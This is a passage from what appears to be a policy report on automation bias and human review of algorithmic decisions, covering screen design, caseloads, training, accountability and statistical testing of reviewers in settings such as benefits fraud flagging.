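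A benefits office can apply the same idea by showing the evidence for a flag next to the documents that might contradict it. Suppose 10 flags in 100 are wrong and a full check takes 20 minutes. A caseworker who checks every flag spends 200 minutes for each wrong one she finds. If the screen shows the employer's figure beside the payslip and a check takes two minutes, she spends only 20. But if better software gets only one flag in 100 wrong, she again spends 200 minutes for each wrong flag, even with the two-minute check, and may well stop checking.

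The maze experiments favoured explanations in that every wrong answer came with a visible mistake. If software flags a claimant partly because she recently moved house, an explanation can describe the calculation accurately without indicating whether she committed fraud. Similarly, a judge who reads why a defendant has a high score has no visible mistake to look for, because the score is a prediction about next year.

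### Showing how the algorithm works

A screen can also explain how the algorithm works in general, so that the reviewer can work out when to distrust it. According to the EDPS, many scholars recommend that high-stakes decisions use algorithms people can read for themselves, such as decision trees.

Walter describes a 2022 online experiment he ran with Biermann and Horton. Participants who received a simple explanation of a biased algorithm were more likely to notice the bias, but their decisions were no better on average. Noticing poor advice and correcting it are separate skills. For example, a caseworker who learns that her software treats foreign-born claimants too harshly still has to work out which of their cases it got wrong.

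Seeing the whole algorithm doesn't give reviewers the facts that the algorithm leaves out. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2018) had people predict apartment prices with help from models that used two or eight features. For one apartment, the two-feature model's prediction was 83% too high and the eight-feature model's was 69% too high. Someone who could see every number in either formula would still have needed to know why that apartment was cheap.

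### Stated confidence

A confidence figure can help a reviewer decide where to spend her time, but only if it is calibrated, meaning that the AI is right in about 80% of the cases where its stated confidence is 80%. In the beer and book review tasks, the AI made seven of its eight mistakes on the 25 reviews, out of 50, where its confidence was lowest. A reviewer with time to check only half the reviews could have used the confidence figures to pick those 25.

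It is less certain whether people use such figures well. The beer experiment had no group that saw the advice without the confidence figure, so the rise from 82% to 89% may have come from the advice alone. In the meal experiment, participants who also saw a confidence figure when the AI was unsure did not do significantly better than those who saw only the explanation. Signals of reliability did improve doctors' scores in the ChatGPT-5.1 trial. But the AI still misled the knee clinicians even when its stated confidence was low.

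An AI's confidence figures don't automatically match how often it is right, and Bansal and colleagues had to correct theirs before showing them to anyone. Participants then made up their own rules for using the figures. Some trusted the AI when its confidence was above 65%, while others wanted 90% or more. A figure can also be right on average but wrong for a particular group. If 80 in 100 flags are right overall but only 60 in 100 are right for foreign-born claimants, "80% confident" gives a caseworker false assurance about flags on the people a regulator may be most worried about.

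Reviewers are less likely to notice an AI's mistakes when it reports high confidence. An agency that uses the AI's confidence to decide which cases to check should therefore still check some high-confidence cases at random.

### Warnings and feedback

The easiest change is to add a banner reminding the caseworker of automation bias. It would help an agency meet the AI Act's awareness requirement, but the evidence that such warnings work is weak. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical research in which making doctors think during a diagnosis improved accuracy more than teaching them about errors beforehand.

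Feedback on past decisions is more specific than a warning. In the experiment with the biased algorithm, participants who received feedback made better decisions and were better at identifying the bias. Walter considers feedback promising where the algorithm, the task, the data and the reviewer stay the same. If the agency updates its software every few months, a caseworker may be learning about mistakes the software no longer makes.

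X-ray screening operators can get feedback even though real threats are rare. The EDPS describes Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional threats at unpredictable times. Operators learn immediately whether they caught each one. A benefits agency could similarly plant false flags in invented files, though caseworkers would spend time on claimants who don't exist.

Feedback from real cases is harder to collect fairly. A caseworker hears about a wrongly stopped payment when the claimant appeals, but she may never hear about a fraud she let through. If appeals are her only feedback, she will learn to override more flags, whether or not she should. A single dramatic case can also mislead her, as apparently happened to the weaker bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city. An agency would do better to investigate a random sample of both stopped and continued payments and show each caseworker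 her error rates.

### Evidence without a recommendation

A screen could show the conflicting income figures without the flag. The caseworker could not then copy the software's answer, but she would also lose the benefit of a good one. In the meal experiment, compared with people who got immediate advice, people without AI found the right ingredient far more often on questions where the AI would have been wrong, but they got fewer questions right overall (42% versus 56%).

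Those participants had only the photograph, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if software picked out the relevant evidence for them. Bansal and colleagues came closer to testing this with a version that highlighted the best evidence for each of the two most likely answers, but it still showed the AI's recommendation. When the AI was unsure, people who saw evidence for both answers agreed with it less often than people who saw evidence for one. They were not significantly more accurate, perhaps because someone who doubts the AI's answer still has to find the right one.

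Selecting evidence can also steer a decision. If the software shows a caseworker only the payslips that look suspicious, she can guess what it would have recommended. Showing evidence without a score is worth testing where the algorithm is not very accurate. But in the child welfare trial, children had fewer injuries when workers could see a score, which is a reason for caution about removing scores everywhere.

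### Three months with one group of reviewers

The meal experiment took participants about 15 minutes, the beer and book reviews 13 and the mazes about 20, but a caseworker may use the same screen for years. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. The tutors reviewed conversations between students and an AI learning assistant and had to comment on at least five a week.

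The tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their comments changed anything. In the ninth week, the researchers added five features to the screen that let tutors filter the conversations, save them for later, share them with each other, message students and receive comments on their own feedback. The researchers also changed the assistant's instructions to reflect what the tutors had said so far.

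The tutors particularly valued choosing which conversations to read and sharing them with colleagues. In questionnaires, all but one reported a greater sense of mastery than before. But they still doubted whether their work made any difference, and Faas and colleagues concluded that no interface design could fix this while tutors rarely saw their comments lead to changes in the assistant.

The study measured how the tutors experienced the work, not how many errors they caught. They used the new features for only about three weeks. More interesting work may keep reviewers attentive, but if tutors filter for the conversations they find most interesting, they could miss mistakes in the dull ones.

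Nobody had decided how the assistant ought to behave, and this problem with the task itself matters at least as much to a drafter. The tutors contradicted each other, and one noticed having judged the same behaviour in opposite ways in different conversations. A screen can display a standard and show reviewers where they disagree about it, but the lecturer has to set that standard, as the legislature or the agency does in a benefits office.

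### Requiring a feature or requiring a result

A required design feature such as an explanation is as easy to inspect as a required human reviewer, and a small agency can comply without running an experiment. But explanations made participants in the beer and law school tasks worse at resisting wrong advice.

How much a feature helps depends on the task, the evidence and the algorithm's error rate. An explanation that saves time in a large maze saves almost none in a small one. A 30-second pause helps a caseworker who has payslips to read, but not a bail judge who has no useful evidence to check the score against.

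Cognitive forcing may also do more harm as the algorithm gets better. In the meal experiment, it raised the share of correct answers from 8% to 27% where the AI was wrong and apparently lowered it from 72% to 67% where the AI was right. If those rates held for other AI systems, forcing would improve overall accuracy only where the AI was wrong more than about 21% of the time. With an AI that was wrong 5% of the time, people would give about four fewer correct answers in 100. These estimates are rough because the drop from 72% to 67% may be partly chance, but they suggest that a legislature shouldn't require forcing for every algorithm based on one experiment. Forcing could still be worth the loss in accuracy if following wrong advice does far more harm than rejecting right advice.

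Requiring a test result avoids these problems because it leaves the design open. The provider or agency would have to show that reviewers using the screen catch enough of the algorithm's wrong advice without rejecting too much of its right advice. Testing costs more, and a result for one version of the software may not hold for the next. Walter proposes including feedback in such tests, and it makes sense to include other features too. A small agency could rely on a test done elsewhere if the task, the staff and the algorithm's error rate were similar.

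A regulator should mainly require a satisfactory test result, and mandate only a few features that are useful whatever the test shows. The reviewer should be able to open the file from the screen that displays the advice, so that she can check the evidence. The system should also record when she opens each document and when she decides. Decisions about explanations, confidence figures and forced pauses are better based on the test results.

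### Rewriting the benefits screen

The caseworker's screen first showed a red label, a score and a language model's reasons. The table describes a replacement for that screen. For the examples, we assume that 30 out of every 100 flags from the software are wrong.

| Old screen | New screen | Support | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red "HIGH RISK" label comes first | Payslips and the claimant's statement come first, and the caseworker records "stop", "continue" or "enquire" before seeing the flag | Buçinca and colleagues | No gain in overall accuracy |
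| Red lettering | Plain black text | The EDPS warns that colours can encourage hasty acceptance | It cites no experiment on colour |
| "Score: 87" | "Of 100 similar flags, 70 were right" | Bansal and colleagues, and the trial of reliability signals with doctors | Results on confidence are mixed, and the figure must hold for each group |
| Paragraph of reasons from a language model | "Employer reported $1,240 for March. Payslip shows $940", with both documents alongside | Vasconcelos and colleagues | Helps only if the documents can reveal the mistake |
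| No information about past decisions | Monthly error rates from a random sample of her stopped and continued payments | The biased-algorithm experiment that Walter describes | Investigating the sample takes staff time |

The "Stop payment" button should also change, so that stopping a payment takes as much effort as continuing it. If stopping takes one click and continuing requires a written justification, a tired caseworker has a reason to stop the payment. None of these experiments tested buttons, but the change follows from Vasconcelos and colleagues' finding that people respond to the effort each option requires.

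Moving the flag down the screen will achieve little if the agency sends the reviewer only flagged claims, because she will know that each one is flagged before she opens it. The agency could mix in unflagged claims. Adding one for every flagged claim would double her files, but it would also give her a chance to find frauds that the software missed. Mixing the claims on only one day a month would add less work and still show how much the flag usually influences her, but it would protect only the claimants whose files she saw that day.

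Nobody has tested the new screen as a whole, and its parts come from experiments on meals, mazes and reviews. The parts may also interfere with each other. A caseworker who has already recorded "stop" might take the flag as confirmation and never look at the two income figures. The agency should compare the old and new screens on the same files before it switches, and keep the old one if caseworkers make fewer harmful mistakes with it.

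## Choosing reviewers and setting their working conditions

A better screen won't help a caseworker who has no time to look at it. The agency decides how many files she gets, how she is trained, and what happens to her if she disagrees with the software. Even if a law requires a trained reviewer with authority to change the result, as Colorado's and California's rules do, the agency can still make review impossible by assigning her too many files.

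### Time and caseload

A caseworker who reviews 300 flagged files in a seven-hour day has 84 seconds for each. If meetings and phone calls take two hours, she has 60 seconds.

If a proper reading takes ten minutes, 300 files need 50 hours of work, which is a seven-hour day for just over seven caseworkers. One caseworker working alone that day could read about 33 files properly if she spent only 20 seconds on each of the others. She would have to choose those 33 at a glance, and some wrong flags may be apparent only from reading the payslips.

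Suppose the law says that a trained caseworker with power to override must consider the payslips before stopping a payment. The agency can train her, write the power to override into her job description, put the payslips on her screen, and then assign her 300 files a day, which leaves too little time to consider them. An inspector who reads the agency's procedures would find nothing wrong. A drafter could prevent this by requiring the agency to time a sample of careful reviews and base the caseload on the result. A minimum time per file is easier to evade, because she can leave one file open while she works on another.

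The best-known allegation that reviewers spent only seconds on each case concerns Cigna, an American health insurer. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, based on internal company records, that over two months in 2022 Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 payment requests picked out by software, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the software only checked whether the codes on common, low-cost claims matched its coverage policies, and that the check didn't deny anyone care because it came after treatment.

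The 1.2-second average doesn't mean that a doctor looked at every claim for that long, since doctors could sign denials in batches. Cigna's reply is also partly convincing, because a doctor adds little to a comparison of two codes. But a patient may still have to pay the bill, and a regulator who accepted Cigna's description of the software could ask what the doctor's signature was for.

Research gives more support to the concern that reviewers have too little time than to any particular time limit. Barot (2024), in *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, a literature review for the CNIL, reports that people with very little time to deliberate follow the algorithm closely. The EDPS recommends "appropriate and sufficient time" and notes that this depends on the task. Confirming that a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether the driver is breaking the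 law. Neither source says how long it takes to review a benefits file, so the agency has to measure this itself.

### Knowledge and independence

Knowledge of the subject helps reviewers resist wrong advice, as the mammogram study suggested. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, found a larger difference between two levels of training. The odds of automation bias among the more senior residents were 0.09 times those among the juniors. If the juniors followed wrong advice half the time, the seniors would follow it about 8% of the time. The sample was small and the residents read written cases, not scans, so the exact figure is unreliable.

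By contrast, *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* (Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci, 2024), a guide for the British public sector, says that automation bias affects experts as much as novices. This is hard to reconcile with the findings on radiologists. Perhaps expertise protects people when it lets them see the right answer for themselves, and protects them less when their job is to monitor a machine. To review fraud flags, an agency should therefore look for people who know how employers report wages.

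The person who reviews an appeal should also be independent of whoever made the first decision. A junior colleague may be reluctant to overrule her manager, and any reviewer who can see the first decision may use it as her starting point. The EDPS says that having two people decide separately, without seeing each other's answers, reduces the influence of the first judgment. But if both see the same flag, they can still make the same mistake, so an agency shouldn't assume that adding a second person provides an independent judgment.

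According to the EDPS, Laux also proposes rotating people out of oversight roles so that they don't come to share the organisation's interests. But this removes reviewers just as they become experienced.

### What training changes

The flight-simulator experiment with partners also compared three briefings. Skitka told one group of students that they could check the aid's instructions and a second group that they had to. The third group also had to check, and learned about automation bias and the two kinds of error it causes.

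| Briefing | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| You can check the aid | 3.84 |
| You must check the aid | 3.31 |
| You must check, and here is how automation bias works | 2.59 |

Only the third briefing made a statistically significant difference. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen had no effect. The third briefing's effect gives some support to the AI Act's awareness duty, and this evidence is stronger than the evidence for bare warnings that a system can be wrong. But the students still followed 43% of the wrong instructions straight after that briefing, and none of the briefings helped students notice events that the aid failed to announce.

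People seem to learn more about those silent failures by experiencing some. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke and diagnosed the fault. The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail. For half of them, it also missed two of the ten faults during training. In the test that followed, it missed two more faults and then gave one wrong diagnosis.

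| | Only told about failures | Also experienced missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second | 22% | 18% |

The groups differed only at the first fault, presumably because everyone had seen the aid fail by the second. Without training that shows the aid failing, a caseworker may first learn that it can fail during a real case.

The training made almost no difference to the other kind of error, which is following a wrong diagnosis. About 74% of the students did so, and a fifth of those had looked at all the readings that proved the diagnosis wrong. The reverse happened in an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, where wrong diagnoses during training made people check diagnoses more carefully but didn't make them watch the system more closely when the aid gave no warning. A benefits agency should therefore train its staff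 on both wrongly flagged claims and frauds the software missed, because practice with one may not carry over to the other.

These percentages come from about ten people in each group, tested on the day of their training, so they are too weak a basis for a national curriculum. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* also concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That conclusion does not rule out their reducing it.

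Training can also make people more suspicious of the software without making them better at spotting its mistakes. In the antidepressant study, according to Barot, clinicians who were more familiar with machine learning followed its recommendations less often, whether the recommendations were right or wrong. A course that shows only the software's worst mistakes might have the same effect, so training should include plenty of correct flags.

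### Making reviewers answer for accuracy

*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) tested whether people rely less blindly on a computer when they must answer for the result. Volunteers made fewer automation-bias errors when they were held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was 60% or 80% reliable. They made more mistakes with the less reliable aid, except when they were held accountable.

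Other attempts to use accountability failed. It made no significant difference to the airline pilots whom Mosier and colleagues studied. In *Check the box!*, 93 people, mostly psychology students, chose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, with a dashboard that rated three of each ten applicants wrongly. The researchers told one group that Article 22 of the GDPR required them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the selection and that they would have to explain it afterwards. This group neither checked more nor chose better than people given only basic instructions. A warning that such systems make errors did increase checking.

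The difference may arise because people can justify almost any choice, for instance by pointing to the dashboard, but can't justify a wrong answer that somebody will find. If so, a declaration of responsibility in a caseworker's contract will achieve little, and regular checks on a sample of her decisions will achieve more. This is a guess that fits the results, but no study here tested it directly.

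It also matters what the agency holds a reviewer accountable for. Australia's Robodebt scheme compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and sent out debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but the EDPS reports that many processed them without a proper review because management's targets rewarded the number issued rather than accuracy. As in Michigan, a slower review might not have been enough, since Zerilli and colleagues trace the wrong debts to the averaging of people's incomes.

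### The price of disagreeing

Expert reviewers are not a safeguard unless they have the power to change how an algorithm is used. When England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but according to the EDPS, the group could not change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

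Formal power may not be enough either. In the Polish job centres, some managers discouraged changes to the algorithm's categories because they feared scrutiny from above. Barot adds that departing from the algorithm can seem risky to a reviewer if the organisation holds the algorithm responsible for the decision.

Paperwork can add to this pressure if reviewers must give written reasons only when they override the software. Many organisations would find that rule natural, and the EDPS itself suggests that operators might have to explain why they rejected an output. If a reason takes three minutes to write, a caseworker with 84 seconds per file loses the time for two other files whenever she disagrees. The obvious remedy is to require reasons for accepting an output too, but this can take a lot of time. The table assumes 100 flags a day, of which she overrides ten.

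| Rule | Time spent writing each day | Extra writing for an override |
|---|---|---|
| Three-minute reasons for overrides only | 30 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Three-minute reasons for every decision | 5 hours | None |
| One line for every decision, naming the document that settled it (30 seconds) | 50 minutes | None |
| Three-minute reasons for a random tenth of all decisions | 30 minutes | None on average |

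If the caseworker had to write full reasons for every decision, she would have two hours left to read 100 files, or 72 seconds each, and would write at length about files she had hardly read. Requiring reasons for a random tenth of files takes no more time than requiring them only when she overrides the software. It also means that disagreeing no longer brings extra writing, provided the system picks the files after she decides. However, the agency would see her reasons for only about one override a day, and those reasons could help it find faults in the software.

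A legislature may also want to require reviewers to give full reasons for stopping a payment but only a single line for continuing it, because someone who loses an income should get a reason whatever the software advised. This rule would favour the claimant, and the legislature should state this in the statute.

Requiring a supervisor to approve overrides creates the same imbalance. Allegheny County's screeners overrode faulty scores despite such a rule, but their supervisors could approve the overrides and did. Where supervisors have their own targets, an agency could have them approve a random sample that includes both overrides and decisions that follow the algorithm.

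### Losing the skill to review

Reviewers who mostly confirm automated decisions may gradually lose the skill to make those decisions themselves, as Bainbridge feared for plant operators. The most direct recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system to point out possible growths. Doctors there still performed some examinations without it. In examinations done without AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients during the three months before the system was introduced and 22.4% during the three months after.

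That is a worrying fall for experienced doctors over a few months. But nobody randomly assigned patients to the two periods, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some or all of it. The study also can't show whether the skill would return with practice. And searching a moving image for growths is rather different from weighing a claimant's documents.

Evidence on reasoning is thinner. *Large language models in emergency medicine education*, a review, warns that trainees who use the models to get answers may fail to develop independent diagnostic reasoning. It cites mostly viewpoints and surveys for this. The concern is still sensible, and Bainbridge reported a similar one about later generations of plant operators. A new caseworker who has only confirmed flags may likewise never learn to assess a claim.

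The agency could let caseworkers decide some claims without the software. In the earlier example, reviewers were right 75% of the time alone and 83% with advice, so deciding 50 of every 1,000 claims alone would add about four mistakes. Caseworkers could instead practice on old claims with known outcomes, which would avoid those mistakes and require only staff time. There is little direct evidence that either remedy works, but both would show the agency whether its reviewers could still decide claims adequately if the software failed.

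### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system they barely control goes wrong. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human operator protects the technological system and its builder's reputation by absorbing the blame.

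A case the EDPS describes shows how this can happen and why it is hard to judge. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. American investigators found that her distraction had kept her from acting in time, but also that Uber had not done enough to make sure its drivers paid attention. Prosecutors charged the driver and not the company. She was plainly at fault, but Uber had given her the kind of monitoring task that Bainbridge warned about.

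A benefits agency could do the same to a caseworker with 300 files. When a newspaper finds a family that wrongly lost its income, the agency can point to her name on the decision and discipline her. If it leaves the caseload and the software unchanged, as it can, the next caseworker will make the same mistake.

The reply is that somebody has to answer for the decision. If no name appears on it, the agency can blame the software, the vendor can blame the agency's data, and the claimant has nobody to question. Cummings warns in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that accountability may erode if a computer system weakens its user's sense of moral agency. The experiments in which accountable people made fewer errors also give this reply some practical support.

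There is also some evidence that the public doesn't automatically blame the nearest person. In *The algorithm let them do it, the algorithm helped them do it*, people read about apparently biased decisions in courts, hiring, admissions and healthcare. They held the human decision-maker less responsible if an AI system had contributed, and a human adviser's involvement reduced responsibility by about as much. We can't infer much from this about employers and prosecutors, who have their own reasons for choosing whom to blame. The result also raises the opposite worry, that an official could use the software as an excuse.

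The two positions are compatible if people answer for what they control. The caseworker can answer for whether she read the payslips and gave her real reasons, her manager for the number of files, and the head of the agency for the choice of software. A drafter could write:

> Each decision must name the caseworker who made it and the manager who set the caseload. The agency may not penalise a caseworker for a wrong decision if it did not give her the documents, authority and time that the review required.

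This would make the agency produce its caseload figures before it punished anyone. It wouldn't protect a reviewer who had ten minutes for a case and spent them on her phone.

### Which recommendations rest on evidence

The EDPS writes that empirical evidence must drive the design of human oversight. Its own organisational recommendations meet that standard to different degrees.

| Recommendation | Support the EDPS offers | How far it goes |
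|---|---|---|
| Give reviewers enough time | A paper on automation bias in time-critical aviation | Supports the principle, but sets no limit for office work |
| Show trainees real system failures | The experiment by Bahner and colleagues | Direct but small, and only for failures of the kind trainees saw |
| Let staff override without fear | The Joint Research Centre study, in which professionals put company interests first | Shows that the employer's aims affect decisions, but did not test protection for staff |
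| Provide stable jobs, fair pay and healthy hours | Reports on the treatment of content moderators | A good reason to treat people decently, with no measure of errors caught |
| Look for faults in the system before blaming the operator | Experience from aviation accidents | A reasonable analogy, not a test |
| Have reviewers explain rejected outputs | None | May discourage justified overrides unless confirmations carry the same burden |

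A drafter doesn't need to wait for experiments on all of these. Fair pay and protection from scapegoating are worth having even if they never help reviewers catch a wrong flag, but an agency shouldn't be allowed to cite them as proof that its reviewers catch mistakes. The rule should also set the caseload, because giving reviewers only 84 seconds per case can cancel the benefit of every other item in the table.

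## Testing, monitoring and proving that human involvement works

An agency can improve its caseworkers' screens, training and caseloads and still not know whether the caseworkers catch wrong flags. To find out, it has to give them flags it knows to be wrong and count how many they override.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts this kind of test with a checklist. An auditor with a checklist would ask whether reviewers have had training and been told about automation bias, and whether the system has a stop button. A checklist is cheap, but an office could pass while its staff missed most of the errors. In a test, reviewers would work with the system for a set time while researchers recorded whether they noticed and corrected bad outputs. The paper leaves open the details of the test, which can change the result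 a good deal.

### A test before use

The agency should test the caseworkers who will use the software, with their usual screen and number of files. If it plans to give them 300 files a day, it should test them at 300 a day. Volunteers from head office with time to spare would probably do better, but the agency could infer little from their results about how caseworkers perform on a normal working day.

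The files should come from closed cases that investigators have since examined fully, so that the agency knows the right answers. The agency should choose them at random rather than rely on appealed cases, which are unusual. The sample should include some frauds that the software missed, or the test will measure only how people respond to flags.

The agency then adds extra cases in which the advice is wrong. It's better to use the software's own past mistakes than to reverse its answer on some files. Reversed answers may be easier to spot than real errors, and they would not reveal mistakes that caseworkers share with the software, such as Michigan's averaging of wages. Invented errors are best kept for faults the agency fears but hasn't yet seen.

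The test compares caseworkers alone, the software alone, and caseworkers with the software's advice. For the software alone, the agency only needs to check the advice against the right answers. For the other two, it can put caseworkers in pairs and give each pair two sets of files. One caseworker decides set A with the advice and set B without it, and the other does the reverse. The agency then has both kinds of decision on every file, and nobody sees the same file twice.

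Before anyone sees the results, the agency should set pass marks for wrong advice caught and right advice rejected, and decide which groups of claimants to report on separately. Otherwise a disappointing result may tempt it to look for a measure on which the reviewers did well. Someone other than the software's vendor should hold the correct answers.

### How many files the test needs

Suppose the agency wants to estimate the share of wrong advice its caseworkers catch, to within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence. The standard formula is:

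cases needed = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ margin²

Here p is the share they catch, and 1.96 is the number of standard errors on each side of the estimate that gives 95% confidence. Nobody knows p before the test, so the agency uses 0.5, which gives the largest answer:

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.1² = 96.04, or 97 cases after rounding up

To find 97 cases of wrong advice, the agency needs about 1,940 files if the software is wrong 5% of the time. Reading them takes 323 hours at ten minutes a file. If the agency plants enough errors to make one file in five wrong, it needs only 485 files and 81 hours.

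The formula assumes that the 97 answers are independent, as they would be if 97 caseworkers each saw one wrong flag. In practice each caseworker sees several. A careful one catches most of hers and a hurried one misses most, so ten answers from one person say less about the whole staff than one answer from each of ten people. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the number of cases by the design effect:

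design effect = 1 + (cases per reviewer − 1) × correlation between one reviewer's answers

If each caseworker sees ten cases and the correlation is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, and the agency needs 97 × 1.9, or about 185 cases. That takes 19 caseworkers, or 20 if they work in pairs. The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption that a small pilot could check. If it were 0.3, the agency would need 359 cases. The cases should also differ, because if every caseworker saw the same ten errors, the result could depend on a few obvious ones.

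The 185 cases give one overall figure. To measure foreign-born and native-born claimants separately with the same precision, the agency needs about 185 cases from each group. Even then, a gap of up to about 14 points between the groups could be due to chance, because both figures are uncertain.

The pass mark has to allow for this uncertainty. If the law requires caseworkers to catch half of the wrong flags and they catch 55% in the test, the true share could be between 45% and 65%. A legislature that wants the agency to bear the burden of proof should require the bottom of the range to be above 50%, which would take a test result of just over 60%.

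### Converting the results back to ordinary work

Planting errors makes the test practical, but it also makes reviewers look more useful than they are. Suppose caseworkers override 60% of wrong flags and 5% of correct ones. The table applies these rates to 1,000 flagged files, first with the share of wrong flags in the test and then with the share in ordinary work.

| | Test, 20% of flags wrong | Ordinary work, 5% of flags wrong |
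|---|---|---|
| Errors if the software decides alone | 200 | 50 |
| Wrong flags that caseworkers miss | 80 | 20 |
| Right flags that caseworkers override | 40 | 48 |
| Errors with caseworkers | 120 | 68 |

With the same skill, the caseworkers reduce errors by 80 in the test but add 18 in ordinary work. A vendor could truthfully advertise the test result, so a rule should require the agency to recalculate accuracy at the software's real error rate.

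The recalculation is still likely to overstate how well the caseworkers perform, because they may catch fewer than 60% of errors when errors are rare. The only way to find out is to test them under those conditions.

### Testing people without their noticing

Caseworkers may also behave differently because they know they are being tested. Most would probably take more care, since their manager will see the results, although some may take less because no claimant depends on the answer. If most do take more care, a failed test is more informative than a passed one, because staff who miss errors during a test are unlikely to catch them in their normal work.

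Once the software is in use, the agency can avoid much of this problem by hiding test files among the real ones, as airports do when they insert fictional threats into X-ray images. It should tell staff that it does this, without identifying the files. If 20 caseworkers each handle 30 files a day and one file in 100 is a test, the office gets six test files a day and would collect 185 in about six weeks. The tests would take one hour of staff time a day across the whole office.

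If the agency planted a false flag on a real claimant's live file as a test, a family could lose its income. The test files should therefore be copies of closed cases with new names and account numbers, and the computer system should block any payment change or letter that results from them. The system should also keep the test files out of the agency's statistics and out of the data used to train the next version of the software.

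Blocking the letters that a test case would trigger isn't always enough to prevent real consequences. A child welfare screener who believes an invented report may telephone a school or send a colleague to the house, and a real child may have to wait while she works on it. Where an agency can't keep the effects of a test inside the office, it should test staff in a separate session, even though they will know they are being tested.

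Ten planted errors are far too few to justify disciplining an individual caseworker. A caseworker who catches half of all wrong flags in the long run will, by chance, catch three or fewer out of ten about 17% of the time.

### What to watch once the system is in use

An office's ordinary records can also contain signs that review is failing, but each sign has an innocent explanation that somebody needs to rule out.

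| Record | Pattern that suggests trouble | Innocent cause | How to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time stamps | Most decisions take far less time than reading the file | One document settles most of these claims | Time some careful reviews of similar files |
| Overrides by reviewer | One caseworker overrides much less than her colleagues | She gets the simpler claims | Assign files at random for a month |
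| Overrides by group | Caseworkers override flags on native-born claimants more often than flags on foreign-born ones | The software makes more mistakes about native-born claimants | Investigate a random sample of flags from each group |
| Blind second review | A second caseworker, who sees neither the flag nor the first decision, would often have continued payments that the first one stopped | The flag was right and the second caseworker missed the fraud | Investigate the files on which they disagree |
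| Appeals | Claimants win a large share of appeals | They supplied documents that the agency had never seen | Record the reason for every reversal |

Chance explains more of these patterns than managers tend to expect. If every caseworker handles 200 flags a month and overrides 10% of them in the long run, most monthly override counts will fall between 12 and 28. A caseworker with 13 overrides and a colleague with 27 may be working in the same way.

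In 2017, the Durham police in England began using a tool that classed suspects as low, moderate or high risk for reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool, which the EDPS calls a classic case of automation bias. That may be right, but frequent agreement doesn't prove it, and a blind second review of some of the same suspects would have been better evidence.

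A second review needs a baseline too. If second reviewers disagree with 20 decisions in 100, the agency should find out how often two caseworkers disagree when neither has seen the flag. If they disagree on 18 in 100, the flag is probably not the main cause of the disagreement, and the agency should check whether its rules are clear.

Of these records, only appeals start with the affected person, but they miss anyone who didn't know about the decision or lacked the energy to contest it. A fall in appeals may mean that decisions have improved or that decision letters have become harder to understand.

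Managers can misuse these records. For example, they can use the time stamps to find the slowest caseworker and tell her to hurry, although she may be the only one who reads the payslips. A rule that requires time stamps should forbid using them to set individual speed targets.

### What one decision can prove

Suppose a regulator finds that a caseworker stopped a payment although a genuine payslip contradicted the flag. She may have followed the flag without looking at the payslip, or she may have read it and wrongly decided it was a forgery. Legal cases usually concern one decision or a handful, and Laux and Ruschemeier point out that this is rarely enough to show automation bias, because establishing a psychological bias takes many data points.

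The claimant can win her appeal by showing that the payslip is genuine, without proving bias. A regulator faces the difficulty if it wants to fine the agency or make it change the way it works for everybody else.

The AI Act adds a further difficulty because it requires providers to enable reviewers to remain aware of automation bias, and awareness is an inner state. Courts do establish inner states, such as intent in a criminal trial. But a provider might argue that it only had to supply the information and was not responsible for what reviewers made of it. Laux and Ruschemeier reject that reading because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. They argue that the occurrence of automation bias could itself be evidence that the provider failed in its duty.

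Their reading gives the duty some force. But people can know about automation bias and still show it, as Skitka's students did straight after learning about it. A missed error is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer was unaware of the bias. A statute that regulated missed errors directly would be simpler than one that inferred awareness from them. Laux and Ruschemeier also think the Act is unnecessarily limited to measures that raise awareness. A lighter caseload, for example, can reduce the bias without raising awareness of it.

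For now, proof is expected to come mainly from expert witnesses. The EU Court of Justice is reluctant to find facts itself and relies heavily on what the parties submit. In earlier cases where the science was uncertain, it considered the experts' credentials and whether they worked for public or private institutions. A company that brings only its own consultants may therefore find it harder to convince the court.

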